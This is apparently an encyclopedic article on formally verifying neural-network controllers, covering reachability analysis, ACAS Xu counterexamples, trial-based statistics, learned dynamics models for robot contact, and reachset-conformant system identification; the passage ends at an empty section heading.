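# Formal safety verification of neural-network controllers: identified models, automatic abstraction, and safe contact with people

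## Why a safety proof for a learned controller needs a model

Formal safety verification of neural-network controllers is a field between control engineering and computer science. It aims to prove mathematically that a machine controlled by a neural network never enters a dangerous state, and a computer usually produces or checks the proof. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure tunes until the outputs serve the task. Such networks now steer drones, cars and legged robots. Engineers test them heavily and find many faults, but each test covers only the situation that was run, while a proof covers every situation its assumptions allow, including ones nobody thought of.

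A safety proof is a theorem about a mathematical model of the robot, because nobody can prove one about the physical robot directly. The proof applies to the physical robot only as far as the model fits it, so the safety guarantee depends mostly on the model's assumptions.

### The loop and its parts

The controller is the function that turns the measured state into a command. For a robot arm, the state might hold the angle and speed of every joint, and the command the torque for every motor. The plant is the physical system that receives the command: the arm, whatever it carries and whatever it touches. Controller and plant together form the closed loop, because the plant's new state goes back into the controller and the cycle repeats. Schilling and Zimmermann (2024), in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, write one turn of the cycle as

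uₖ = N(xₖ₋₁),  xₖ = P(xₖ₋₁, uₖ)

where N is the network, P the plant, u the command and x the state. Real plants keep moving between two runs of the network, so Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, describe the plant by a differential equation, s′(t) = f(t, s(t), u(t)), and hold each command constant for one period, a second in their aircraft example. A function like P or f, together with bounds on whatever it leaves out, is a model.

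Now take a set I of initial states and a set E of states that count as failures. The reachable set R contains every state that the closed loop can attain from I up to some time limit, under every disturbance that the model allows. The loop is safe when R and E have no state in common:

R ∩ E = ∅

In the encounter that Clavière and colleagues analyse, I contains all positions and headings an intruding aircraft can have when it first comes within 8,000 feet, E contains all states in which the two aircraft are less than 500 feet apart, and the time limit is 20 seconds. A controller that keeps its machine parked can often satisfy such a condition but is useless. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, therefore also require every trajectory to enter a goal set before the time runs out.

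### One network, two plants

The smallest interesting controller has two neurons. Each applies the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which passes positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Let the network compute

u = −ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

Only the left-hand term is nonzero when x is positive, and only the right-hand term when x is negative. Both cases give u = −x, so the network always commands a push towards zero as large as the displacement. Let the plant be x⁺ = x + b·u, where x⁺ is the next state and b measures how strongly the machine responds to a command. The loop can start from any state with |x| ≤ 1, and any state with |x| > 2 is unsafe.

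With b = 1, the next state is x − x = 0, and the state stays there. With b = 2.5, the next state is −1.5x, so a start at 1 leads to −1.5 and then to 2.25, which is unsafe. Fitting a stronger motor, for example, could raise b in this way and make a safe controller dangerous without changing any of its weights.

Since x⁺ = (1 − b)x, the loop stays safe forever when b lies between 0 and 2. For any other b, some starting state eventually leaves the safe region, but this can take several steps. At b = 2.1, the displacement grows by a tenth per step, from 1 to 1.95 after seven steps and 2.14 after eight. A proof that covers only seven steps would therefore be correct, even though the loop fails on the eighth.

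Inspecting the network alone could not have caught any of this. It is easy to verify that the command always opposes the displacement and never exceeds it, but this is true for every value of b.

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that advises them to turn left, turn right or carry on. Its original look-up tables take up more than 2 gigabytes, too much for older avionics, so researchers compressed them into 45 small neural networks totalling about 3 megabytes. The networks became a common benchmark, and researchers proved many properties of them, for instance that an intruder approaching from straight ahead always triggers a turn. Such a property covers only a single run of one network, so it leaves out how the aircraft responds and what the networks advise a second later.

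In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) analysed the networks together with a model of the aircraft's motion. They assumed perfect sensors, immediate compliance with every advisory and an intruder that flies straight, then searched backwards from collisions. Their program divides the near-collision states into about 1.27 million pieces and computes the exact set of states that could have led to each piece one second earlier. It keeps the states in which the networks would have issued the advisory that leads to that piece, and repeats the process until no states remain or it reaches a valid starting state. To keep the search finite, it rounds the state to a grid before passing it to the network. The search usually found a collision in under a minute, and the collisions recurred when Bak and Tran replayed them without the rounding. In one of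 them, the drone was already moving clear of the intruder's path when the advisories turned it back.

When Bak and Tran restricted the drone's own speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, the rounded system passed all 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes. At 964 feet per second, they again found a collision. Speed plays the same role here as b in the toy example.

### Why tools settle for a set that is too large

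In general, no program can compute R exactly and check whether it touches E. The problem is undecidable, which means that no algorithm gives a correct yes or no answer for every instance in finite time.

A neural controller can make safety undecidable even when the physics is trivial. Schilling and Zimmermann use a plant that copies the command into the next state, P(x, u) = u. Their network takes three numbers: the current line of a small program and the values of two counters. The program can only add one to a counter, subtract one, or jump to another line if a counter is zero. Each pass through the network carries out one instruction, so the closed loop runs the whole program. An algorithm that could always decide whether the loop reaches the "stop" line could therefore decide whether any such program halts, which a classical theorem shows is impossible. Six hidden layers, integer weights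 and a single starting state are enough for the construction.

This proof is difficult because the control loop can run for an unlimited number of steps. Verifying a single pass through a ReLU network is NP-complete, so an algorithm exists, but it may be slow, and its speed matters a great deal when the network sits inside a loop. If the plant is piecewise linear and the number of steps is fixed, an exact answer is still possible, because each step turns a polyhedron into finitely many polyhedra. If the number of steps is unbounded, a step-by-step search will eventually find an unsafe state if one is reachable, but it may never end if the loop is safe, so it cannot be relied on to prove safety.

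The problem is harder for nonlinear plants. Clavière and colleagues note that it is undecidable even with a time limit, whatever the controller is. Among systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switching, *Bounded epsilon-Reach Set Computation* (2012) names two classes that allow exact answers, timed automata and initialized rectangular automata. Neither class can express even the linear dynamics that control engineers routinely use.

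Tools therefore compute an overapproximation R̃, which contains every state in the true reachable set R and possibly others. If R̃ doesn't overlap the unsafe set E, then neither does R, which proves the system safe. Such a method is sound, meaning that it never proves an unsafe system safe, provided that its assumptions hold. If R̃ does overlap E, the result is inconclusive, because the system may be unsafe or the overlap may contain only states it can't reach.

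False alarms arise easily, as the two-neuron loop shows. With b = 1, the true state is 0 after one step. A crude tool bounds the network separately and finds that x in [−1, 1] gives u in [−1, 1]. Adding the two intervals gives [−2, 2] for the next state and, after another step, [−4, 4]. The tool raises an alarm even though the loop is already at rest, because it ignores the link between x and u, such as the fact that u is −1 whenever x is 1. Better tools keep such links from step to step but need more computing time. Akinwande and colleagues, writing in September 2026, still call scalability the central obstacle, because the best solvers do not yet handle the network sizes and nonlinear dynamics of real applications.

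Overapproximation also allows a safety proof with an imperfect model. Suppose an engineer knows only that b lies between 0.5 and 1.5. Then |x⁺| is at most half of |x| for every possible b, so one short argument proves all those plants safe. If the engineer knows only that b lies between 1.5 and 2.5, the proof fails, even if the actual motor has b = 1.8 and is safe.

### What reinforcement learning leaves behind

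Many neural controllers come from reinforcement learning, in which a program tries commands, observes the resulting state and a numerical reward, and adjusts the weights so that commands that earn high rewards become more frequent. Fulton and Platzer, in *Safe AI for CPS*, reduce the learner to two functions, one that chooses an action and one that updates the learner after each observed transition. Neither function contains a formula for the plant. Such methods are called "model-free", and training produces only a set of weights.

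Controllers are often trained in a simulator, which contains physics in the form of code. Running that code from a given state produces the next state, but a proof must cover all states in a set at once, so a verification tool needs expressions that it can bound. In *DRYVR*, Fan, Qi and colleagues (2017) report that the "models" they encountered in the car industry mix simulation code, differential equations, block diagrams and hand-made look-up tables. They judge that extracting clean mathematics from such a mixture is usually infeasible.

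Many training methods don't use a model, and much industrial simulation code doesn't provide one, but engineers often have equations for the machine itself. In *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight*, Genin, Papusha and colleagues trained their controller with proximal policy optimisation, a standard model-free method, in a two-dimensional flying game where the aircraft have equal, constant horizontal speeds and limited vertical acceleration. Training didn't use the equations of motion, but the researchers had them and could attempt a proof. The equations for an industrial arm's links and joints are also in textbooks. Model-based reinforcement learning trains a predictor of the next state, but without a proved error bound its predictions are only guesses. Engineers tend to lack a trustworthy description of the parts that are harder to model, such as friction,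 an unknown load, or a person's arm in the way.

### What trials can establish

If a model is so hard to get, one might run the robot many times and count. This does yield a rigorous statement, and its size is easy to work out. Let the robot fail with unknown probability p in each run. The chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that remains plausible at 95% confidence makes this chance 0.05, so

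p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, reports that 20 trials without a failure, a typical number for a laboratory experiment, put an upper bound of 13.9% on the failure rate, and that 50 trials, also typical, lower it to 5.8%. A thousand such trials lower the bound to about 0.3%. That is respectable for a research project, but at that rate a robot that makes 500 movements a day could still fail once or twice daily. In aviation, catastrophic failures must occur less than once in 10⁹ flight hours. By the same formula, showing this would take three billion hours without an accident, or about 340,000 years of flying.

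When some of the runs fail, the standard tool is the Clopper–Pearson interval, and *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (2024) describes tighter bounds that need fewer robot runs for the same confidence. However good the statistics, the runs must be independent, and *Physical AI* warns that robot trials often share a setup, an operator or one long session. The runs must also come from the same distribution of conditions that the robot will meet in use, so a thousand runs without failure around trained staff are little evidence of what will happen when a visitor first leans over the bench.

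In ACAS Xu, the chance that random simulation finds a collision depends heavily on the distribution of encounters sampled. Bak and Tran already knew that the system was unsafe, and they tested whether random simulation would have revealed it. With both aircraft at the same altitude, a batch of 1.5 million random encounters contained 17.07 collisions on average, or roughly one in 88,000. With the aircraft closing vertically, the average was 0.07 per batch, so a tester would need about 21 million runs to see one. The collisions found by simulation clustered at low drone speeds. In 150 million same-altitude runs, the fastest drone to collide flew at 452 feet per second, while the backward search found a collision at 882.

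Genin and colleagues' proof work on a flying game also shows that random tests can miss the states that matter most for safety. They call a state critical if the controller can still avoid a collision against the worst possible intruder, but only by picking the right action now. They divided the state space into 23.2 million small cubes, of which 185,000 were critical. Their solver proved the controller safe in 21,400 of the critical cubes, and in more than 90% of the rest it found a concrete state where the controller chose a wrong action. Only 9.9% of randomly sampled scenarios ever entered a critical cube, so about nine in ten random tests could not have exposed these errors.

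Statistical evidence also applies only to the exact system that produced it, so the count of trials starts again from zero if the network is retrained or the gripper is changed. In *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Fulton, Hunt and colleagues (2019) consider this a more important problem than the large number of trials.

### Guarantees from data without a written model

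Some methods fall between counting and proving. They take recorded transitions and produce a certificate, often a barrier function. This is a function of the state that is low on the initial states, high on the unsafe ones, and never rises enough along the motion to get from the low values to the high ones. The survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) sorts the methods for unknown dynamics into those that give a statistical guarantee from random samples, those that assume a limit on how fast the dynamics change, and those that assume a known structure.

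The limit on change is a Lipschitz constant L, meaning that two inputs that differ by r lead to next states that differ by at most L·r. One observation therefore bounds the next states for all nearby inputs. *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees* (2025) uses this property, and its guarantee is deterministic under the stated assumption that a valid L is known. L can be estimated from data, but the guarantee is then only as certain as the estimate. Contact is difficult for a robot because the force on a hand can jump within a millimetre of travel when it meets a hard surface, and L has to be large enough to cover the jump.

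Such methods also need a lot of data. Twenty samples are plenty in one dimension, but a seven-joint arm has fourteen state variables (seven angles and seven speeds), and taking twenty samples along each axis requires about 1.6 × 10¹⁸ points.

*Data-Driven Certificate Synthesis* (2025) compares this Lipschitz-based approach with random sampling on a small electric motor with two state variables. For a certificate with 99% confidence, the Lipschitz-based method needed 257,149 samples and about twelve minutes, while the sampling method needed 1,000 samples and under a second. The sampling method's guarantee is weaker, since up to 1% of new runs drawn like the samples may still go wrong. Counting 1,000 runs without a failure would give a tighter bound of about 0.46% at the same confidence, but the certificate gives engineers a function they can plot and inspect.

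Fan and colleagues use samples in another way. They keep the simulator as a black box and learn how fast neighbouring trajectories drift apart, as a bound of the form

distance at time t ≤ (distance at start) · K·e^(γt).

Given K and γ, the tool can cover all the starting points around a few simulated runs by widening each run into a tube that contains the runs starting nearby. By their calculation, (1/ε)·ln(1/δ) samples are enough to ensure, with probability at least 1 − δ, that K and γ are wrong on less than a fraction ε of cases. For ε = 0.003 and δ = 0.05 that is 999 samples, by the same arithmetic as for the clean trials. Their short proof treats K and γ as fixed in advance, but the algorithm fits them to the samples, so a strict count would be somewhat higher. In their experiments, more than 20 simulated runs gave a bound that held at over 99.9% of fresh test points, but the safety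 theorem requires a bound that always holds.

Known structure is the most powerful of the assumptions. If we know that the toy plant has the form x⁺ = x + b·u with no noise, one observation is enough to determine b. Suppose the plant moves from x = 0.5 to x = −0.75 when u = −0.5. Then b is 2.5 and the loop is unsafe. One sample is enough only because we already knew the formula, so a "data-driven" method here still uses a model, and the data supply its missing parameter.

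Statistical claims are often sufficient. If a failure means a dropped box, enough trials can be run to confirm a tolerable failure rate, and the robot will work under the test conditions, then running trials takes less work than a proof and requires fewer assumptions about physics. Statistical claims are not sufficient when a single failure is intolerable or when someone in the environment can seek out the conditions that cause one. Fulton and Platzer add that a safety argument cannot leave out a disturbance with a 5% probability, because it will happen on a long enough drive.

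### Three conditions on every proof

A safety proof for a learned controller needs a model that covers the real behaviour, a sound computation, and a specification that captures the harm. Any one of these can fail even when the other two are correct.

Fulton and colleagues have a textbook case that shows what happens when the model is off. A car approaches a stop sign at position m. It is at x with speed v, brakes with deceleration b, accelerates with at most A, and takes a new decision at least every ε seconds. It may accelerate only if

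2b(m − x) ≥ v² + (A + b)(Aε² + 2εv).

With this rule the car provably never passes the sign. If v = 10 m/s, b = 5 m/s², A = 2 m/s² and ε = 0.5 s, the rule allows the car to accelerate when it is at least 17.35 metres from the sign. If it accelerates at that distance, half a second later it is doing 11 m/s with 12.1 metres left, which is exactly its braking distance. If the road is wet and the brakes manage only 4 m/s², the car needs 15.1 metres and stops three metres beyond the sign. The proof is still valid, but it used the wrong value for b. The model must also cover more than the machine's own motion. Fulton and colleagues point out that the usual proofs take the positions of obstacles as known and need a complete account of what other agents might do. A partial remedy is to check the model while the machine runs. Fulton and Platzer derive a monitor from the model that compares each observed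 transition with the equations. While the two match, the learner may choose only from actions with a safety proof, but the guarantee lapses once they differ.

Small details of the computation can make a safety proof unsound. Rounding errors in floating-point arithmetic have led some network verifiers to wrong answers. Checking only at discrete time steps can also miss collisions. Bak and Tran check for collisions once per second and say that continuous time would need an extension. Two aircraft that meet head-on at 1,200 feet per second each close 2,400 feet between two checks, so they could pass through the 1,000-foot-wide forbidden zone unnoticed. The collisions that the method found are still real, but its proof for fast drones holds only at the instants it checks.

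A safety proof is only as useful to the people near the machine as its specification. For aircraft, a minimum separation of 500 feet is a reasonable safety requirement, because nobody wants them any closer. Safety is harder to specify for a robot that works beside a person. "Never touch anyone" is easy to write as a set E, but it forbids handing over a tool or guiding a patient's arm. If some contact is allowed, E has to separate harmless touches from harmful ones, which requires limits on force and pressure that can't be derived from the equations of motion.

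## Neural networks as models of a system's dynamics

When engineers lack trustworthy equations for a plant, they can train a neural network to imitate it. This network is separate from the controller. It takes a state and a command and predicts what the plant does next.

Engineers first record the plant in operation and cut the recordings into transitions (xᵢ, uᵢ, xᵢ⁺), each with a measured state, the command sent at that moment and the state one time step later. The simplest model is the one-step predictor

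x̂⁺ = N(x, u),

where the hat marks a prediction. Training tries to minimise a number called the loss, usually the mean squared error over all M recorded transitions:

loss = (1/M) Σᵢ ‖xᵢ⁺ − N(xᵢ, uᵢ)‖².

The training program works out how the loss changes with each weight, adjusts every weight slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this many times. Engineers keep some recordings out of training and compute the loss on them afterwards. If this test error is low, the network predicts well on average in situations like the recorded ones.

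The recordings therefore have to cover the situations that matter. In *Neural Robot Dynamics*, Xu, Heiden and colleagues (2025) used a conventional simulator to generate 100,000 random 100-step trajectories for each robot. They expect random sampling to become ineffective for robots with many more joints, such as humanoids.

### What the network predicts

A plant changes little in a few milliseconds, so a network could reach a low loss just by copying the current state. Many models therefore predict only the change, x̂⁺ = x + N(x, u). Xu and colleagues do this and rescale the outputs so that the velocities, which vary most, don't dominate the loss. Their network also receives the last ten time steps as input.

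A neural differential equation makes the network predict the rate of change:

dx/dt = N(x(t), u(t)).

A numerical solver then integrates this equation to predict future states. The form suits recordings with irregular time steps, and verification tools that work in continuous time can use it directly. One way to train N is to compare its output with measured derivatives, but these are noisy. If a camera takes 148 pictures a second, an error of 0.1 mm in one position changes the computed speed by about 15 mm/s. The alternative is to integrate from one recorded state to the time of the next and compare the result with the recorded state, which takes more computation.

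Both forms need the full state, and sensors often deliver only part of it. An autoregressive model with inputs works from past measurements y and commands u instead:

ŷₖ = N(yₖ₋₁, …, yₖ₋ₚ, uₖ, …, uₖ₋ₚ).

The past measurements replace the missing state. For instance, speed can be calculated from two successive positions. Engineers call the model ARX if N is linear and NARX if it is nonlinear. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (Lützow and Althoff, 2024) also sorts models by how much the engineer knows beforehand. In a white-box model, the equations are known and only the bounds on the uncertainty are missing. In a gray-box model, some parameters are also unknown. In a black-box model, the equations have to be identified from data.

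Much of a robot's physics is in textbooks, so it can be wasteful to learn all of it again. Pfrommer, Halm and Posa (2020), in *ContactNets*, start from Newton's second law over one time step:

M(q)(v⁺ − v) = F(x, u) + Σᵢ Jᵢ(q)ᵀλᵢ,  q⁺ = q + v⁺Δt.

Here q holds the positions, v the velocities and M the masses and inertias. F collects the impulses (force times time) from gravity and the motors, λᵢ is the impulse at the i-th contact, and Jᵢᵀ converts that impulse into its effect on the whole system. Pfrommer and colleagues take M and F as known and learn only the part that concerns contact. Such a model needs less data, but the learned part may be unable to correct a mistake in the part the engineer wrote down.

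Koopman models make the dynamics linear by adding coordinates. Take the system x₁⁺ = 0.9x₁, x₂⁺ = 0.5x₂ + x₁², which is nonlinear because of the square. If z = x₁² becomes a third coordinate, then z⁺ = 0.81z and x₂⁺ = 0.5x₂ + z, and all three updates are linear. Predicting 50 steps ahead now only requires multiplying by the same matrix 50 times. Most systems would need infinitely many extra coordinates for an exact result, so a network learns a finite set that works approximately:

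z = E(x),  z⁺ = Kz,  x̂ = D(z).

The encoder E computes the new coordinates, the matrix K advances them, and the decoder D converts them back into a state. Linear dynamics are much easier to verify, but the decoder is usually nonlinear. The missing coordinates also introduce an error that a safety proof has to bound.

### What universal approximation guarantees

People often justify neural models with the universal approximation theorem. Let σ be a continuous function that is not a polynomial, such as ReLU. Let X be a closed and bounded set in ℝⁿ and f a continuous function from X to ℝᵐ. Then for every ε > 0 there are a number of neurons h, matrices A and C and a vector b such that

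‖f(x) − Cσ(Ax + b)‖ ≤ ε for every x in X,

where σ acts on each of the h components separately. One hidden layer is therefore enough, and the error bound holds at every point of X.

The theorem shows only that suitable weights exist. It gives no method for finding them, and ordinary training may end with much worse ones. It also gives no value for h. For a simple function, one can work out a size by hand. For example, ten straight pieces approximate x² on [0, 1] to within 0.0025, and a ReLU network needs about one neuron per piece. Nobody can do this calculation for a plant with unknown equations. Most importantly for a proof, the theorem gives no error bound for the network an engineer has actually trained.

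The theorem also requires f to be continuous. If f jumps by J at some point, every continuous network has an error of at least J/2 arbitrarily close to the jump, because the network's outputs just before and just after it are nearly equal while the true values differ by J.

### How one-step errors accumulate

A safety proof concerns whole trajectories, so the model has to run on its own predictions. Let f be the true one-step map, with the commands included, and suppose that the network N is never off by more than ε in one step. Let L be the Lipschitz constant of f, the limit on how fast its output can change. Write eₖ for the distance between the predicted state x̂ₖ and the true state xₖ. Then

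eₖ₊₁ = ‖N(x̂ₖ) − f(xₖ)‖ ≤ ‖N(x̂ₖ) − f(x̂ₖ)‖ + ‖f(x̂ₖ) − f(xₖ)‖ ≤ ε + L·eₖ.

The first term is the new error and the second is the old error after the plant has stretched or shrunk it. If the prediction starts from the true state, e₀ = 0, and repeating the step gives

eₖ ≤ ε(1 + L + … + Lᵏ⁻¹) = ε(Lᵏ − 1)/(L − 1)

for L ≠ 1, and eₖ ≤ kε for L = 1. With ε = 0.01 and 50 steps, the bound is about 11.6 for L = 1.1 and about 0.1 for L = 0.9. The two-neuron loop from the previous section has L = |1 − b|, so these are the cases b = 2.1 and b = 1.9. The same model accuracy is useless for one motor and perfectly adequate for another that is slightly weaker.

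The derivation is valid only if ε holds at the predicted states, which may lie outside the recorded data. It also covers the worst case, and typical errors can be far smaller. Xu and colleagues ran their model of a pole on a sliding cart, without motor commands, and compared it with the simulator that had produced its training data. The cart's average position error was 0.2 mm over 100 steps, 4 mm over 500 and 33 mm over 1,000. These errors are small relative to the one-metre pole, but the error over 1,000 steps was well over a hundred times the error over 100.

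One remedy is to train on several steps at once. *Differentiable Simulation of Hard Contacts with Soft Gradients for Learning and Control* (2025) describes fitting simulators to recorded cube tosses this way. Each simulator runs for four steps from a measured state, and the loss compares all the predicted states with the measurements. But Parmar, Halm and Posa (2021) point out in *Fundamental Challenges in Deep Learning for Stiff Contact Dynamics* that the numerical difficulty of the training problem grows exponentially with the number of steps.

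### Why contact is a hard case

Pfrommer and colleagues illustrate the problem with a point mass thrown upwards at speed s from one metre above the ground. The model has to predict its velocity one second later. If s is below 3.905 m/s, the mass lands within that second and stays on the ground, so its velocity is 0. Otherwise it is still in the air, with velocity s − 9.81. Increasing s from 3.90 to 3.91 m/s therefore changes the velocity the model has to predict from 0 to −5.9 m/s.

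Given these two throws, L must be at least 590, so with ε = 0.01 the accumulation bound reaches 5.9 after two steps. Because the velocity jumps by 5.9 m/s, every continuous network must be wrong by at least 2.95 m/s for some throw near the boundary.

Real surfaces give slightly, so the true velocity changes very fast instead of jumping. Parmar and colleagues describe the depth r to which one body sinks into another roughly by

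r″ = −b·r′ − k·r,

where k is the stiffness and b the damping. The impact plays out over a time of about 1/√k. At k = 100 that is 0.1 seconds, or 15 time steps in their experiments, and at k = 2,500 it is only three steps. A stiff contact leaves few measurements of the moment that matters.

Ordinary training makes this worse because it tends to produce a smooth function among the many that fit the data. A smooth curve through the throwing data slopes gently where the true curve drops, so it predicts velocities that no throw produces. Small differences before an impact can also determine what happens after it. For example, a cube that lands on one corner topples left or right depending on which side of the corner its centre of mass lies.

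### The cube-tossing experiments

Pfrommer and colleagues tested their remedy on a real 10 cm acrylic cube, which they tossed onto a wooden surface 750 times under three cameras. After processing the recordings they kept 570 high-quality tosses. Their method doesn't learn the contact impulse directly. It learns the gap φ between each corner of the cube and the ground, which changes smoothly as the cube moves. The jump then comes from three conditions that a solver enforces:

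φ ≥ 0,  λ ≥ 0,  φ·λ = 0.

The cube cannot sink into the ground, the ground can only push, and it pushes only where the gap is zero. (In these conditions λ is just the part of the impulse at right angles to the surface. Friction has a rule of its own.)

To train such a model, Pfrommer and colleagues compute the total contact impulse from each measured transition as M(v⁺ − v) − F. The program then searches for individual impulses that add up to this total, and the loss penalises any mismatch, any push across a gap, any penetration and any friction in the wrong direction. This loss is smooth enough for standard training. A loss that only compared predicted and measured motion could jump, because a tiny change in the estimated ground height could switch an impact on or off.

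The comparison network received the same equations for free flight but had to learn the contact impulse as an ordinary function of the state. In its predictions, the cube sank into the table by more than 20% of its width on average, and training on more tosses hardly helped. With the learned gap, the average was just under 2%. The learned-gap method needed only 32 training tosses to match the best position accuracy the comparison network reached with 256, and it predicted rotation better. The comparison network's errors partly reinforce themselves, because no recording contains a cube inside a table, so once the network predicts one there, it has no nearby data to correct it. The learned-gap method assumes rigid objects that don't bounce.

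Parmar and colleagues then asked how much of the difficulty comes from stiffness alone. They simulated the cube in MuJoCo, a widely used physics simulator, at k = 100, 300 and 2,500, and added measurement noise of about a millimetre and a degree. For comparison, they also ran the simulator from the same noisy states. Its error grew with stiffness too, which shows that noise makes stiff contact harder to predict even with perfect equations. But this effect accounted for only about half of the networks' training error on the stiffest cube. When predicting 50 steps ahead, or a third of a second, networks trained on 5,000 tosses of a stiff cube did worse than networks trained on 50 tosses of a soft one.

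One-step accuracy was also a poor guide to accuracy over longer predictions. Networks with a memory of earlier steps always beat simpler ones at predicting a single step, but did worse over 50 steps on the stiffest cube. Even that cube was unrealistically soft, since it sank 12 mm into the ground, while a real acrylic cube deforms too little to see.

Allen, Lopez Guevara and colleagues (2023), in *Graph network simulators can learn discontinuous, rigid contact dynamics*, tested whether networks need special contact equations, as these results might suggest. They used a general-purpose graph network, which represents objects as linked points and passes information along the links. After training on only 8 to 16 real tosses, it predicted the cube's motion more accurately than highly engineered simulators. They conclude that rigid contact is no fundamental obstacle for a network with a suitable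 architecture. However, their evidence concerns accuracy on recorded tosses, and the J/2 argument still applies to the worst case whenever the network is continuous and the modelled velocity really jumps.

### Contact models since 2025

Later work mostly splits the modeling between a network and conventional code. In Xu and colleagues' system, geometry code finds the nearby surfaces and passes their distances and directions to the network, which predicts the resulting motion. On 85 real cube tosses kept out of training, the average position error was 36 mm for a conventional simulator, 32 mm for the released graph network of Allen and colleagues, 18 mm for Xu and colleagues' model and 17 mm for ContactNets. The two smallest errors are about a sixth of the cube's width. Xu and colleagues trained their model on simulated tosses first and then on real ones. The second stage took less than ten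 minutes, while ContactNets needed twelve hours of training. Xu and colleagues' design also works for jointed robots.

Xu and colleagues also trained controllers entirely inside their learned models and then ran them in the original simulator. In six of seven tasks, the rewards in the learned model and the simulator differed by less than 5%. In the seventh, where a four-legged robot had to spin, the reward was 17% higher in the learned model. A controller trained this way can gain reward from the model's errors without anyone noticing, so it may steer towards states where the model is wrong.

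*FlashNeRD* (2026) leaves more of the simulation to conventional code. Its network is trained on 4.19 million samples and learns only how a robot hand moves when it touches nothing. A conventional solver computes all contacts. In one test, a controller learned to turn a cube in the hand. When the training simulation left out the cube's forces on the hand, the controller completed only an eighth as many targets and dropped the cube twice as often. A model of the robot alone, however accurate, is therefore not enough for such tasks.

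Other researchers still use the network to model contact, but give it information about where contact occurs or could occur. *Contact-Aware Neural Dynamics* (2026) reports lower errors and more stable long predictions when the network receives explicit contact information. In *RiCo*, by Ouyang, Qiao and colleagues (2026), each point on an object's surface receives information from all the other points on the same object, but from other objects and the surroundings only where their surfaces are nearby. The network predicts the motion of a few points, and the program fits a single rigid motion to them so that the object keeps its shape. Over 100 frames, position errors were 31–35% lower than those of earlier models. The average penetration depth still differed from the reference simulation by 2.22 mm. For a surface with a stiffness of 10 newtons per millimetre, that would mean a force error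 of about 22 newtons, so a model can look right on video and still predict force poorly. The tests were mostly in simulation, and Ouyang and colleagues call their results with real billiard balls preliminary.

Real contact data remain scarce. *Learning a Particle Dynamics Model with Real-world Videos* (2026) presents a dataset of 210 collapsing towers of toy cubes and 292 bowling shots, which it describes as the first real-world dataset for collisions between several objects. *Few-Shot Neural Differentiable Simulator* (2026) uses only three recorded pushes of one cube into another to set the contact parameters of a conventional simulator, which then generates 3,000 trajectories to train a graph network. The network therefore also learns any errors in the simulator.

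### Average error and worst-case error

All of these experiments report average errors, and a proof needs a bound that holds everywhere in a region. Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics*, state the requirement as

|fⱼ(x) − Nⱼ(x)| ≤ ε for every x in X and every output j.

If a network N predicts the next state from every state x with an error of at most ε in each component, the true next state is N(x) + d, where no component of d exceeds ε in size. A verification tool can then work with N and treat d as a disturbance. A low test error doesn't provide such an ε.

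The thrown mass shows that a network can have a small mean squared error and still have a large worst-case error. Suppose a network predicts the velocity perfectly except in a band 0.1 m/s wide around the boundary, where it replaces the jump with a steep straight line. If the test throws are spread evenly over a range of 8 m/s, the mean squared error is about 0.036, a root-mean-square error of 0.19 m/s, but the worst error is 2.95 m/s. Roughly one throw in 120 has an error above 1 m/s, so a test set of 100 throws has a 44% chance of including none. The same gap appears in systems without contact. Mathiesen and colleagues trained a Koopman model to a mean squared error of 0.002 and still found starting states from which its error exceeded 0.1.

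Training can target the worst-case error more directly. Mathiesen and colleagues add the largest error in each batch of samples to the loss, and report that this greatly reduces the number of samples needed. Because the loss covers only sampled points, they prove the error bound separately after training.

Even a model with the right physics can have a large worst-case error when it predicts contact. If a model of the thrown mass has the ground one centimetre too high, the boundary between throws that have landed and throws still in the air moves by 0.01 m/s. For every throw between the true and modelled boundaries, the model predicts a mass at rest that is really falling at 5.9 m/s. Adding a disturbance of that size everywhere would make the model useless. It is much better to treat the ground height as uncertain and include both outcomes near the boundary. Parmar and colleagues describe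 a related problem for networks that correct an existing simulator. If the simulator puts the jump in the wrong place, the network has to cancel it and learn another beside it.

All this assumes that we can evaluate f, or at least bound it, throughout the region. For a physical robot we have only measurements, so engineers have to make the model's uncertainty large enough to enclose them. Lützow and Althoff note that a finite number of samples can never prove that this uncertainty also encloses all the behavior that was not measured.

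## Identifying models that enclose the measured behaviour

A model fitted by least squares runs through the middle of the data, so the real plant sometimes ends up above its prediction and sometimes below. Suppose x⁺ = 0.9x is the best fit to some plant, and the state is unsafe if it is above 0.92 after one step. From x = 1 the model predicts 0.9, which is safe. If the plant once moved from 1 to 0.93, a safety proof for the model does not hold for the plant. More data would improve the estimate of the average but would not reduce the plant's scatter around it.

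Liu (2024) points out in *Modeling and Identification for Formally Safe Human-Robot Interaction* that the accuracy a model needs depends on its purpose. A model used for a safety proof has to include everything the plant can do, but it may be quite far from the plant on average.

### Reachset conformance

The formal condition concerns outputs, the quantities that sensors measure and that the specification mentions. Let Yₖ(plant) be the set of outputs that the plant can produce at step k from a given starting state under given inputs, and let Yₖ(model) be the same set for the model. The model is reachset-conformant if

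Yₖ(plant) ⊆ Yₖ(model)

for every step k, every admissible starting state and every admissible input sequence. The model then overapproximates the plant's outputs, so a safety proof carries over. Nothing weaker would do for every possible safety property. If the plant can produce an output y at step k that the model can't, we only have to declare y unsafe at that step, and the model passes while the plant fails.

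A conformant model can be crude because conformance concerns only its outputs. For a mobile robot that must not drive into pedestrians, Liu models a person as a point that can accelerate in any way up to a fixed limit. People don't walk like that, but the proof depends only on their positions. The conformance check compared pedestrians' positions in a video dataset with the positions the model could reach.

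In practice, engineers can only test whether each recorded output lies in Yₖ(model) for the run that produced it. Tools compute overapproximations of this set, so a recorded output may lie inside the computed set but outside the exact one. A safety proof that uses a tighter overapproximation may then leave out recorded behaviour. Lützow and Althoff therefore require the verification algorithm to be the same as the one used for the conformance check, or a coarser one.

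### Other ways to relate a model to a plant

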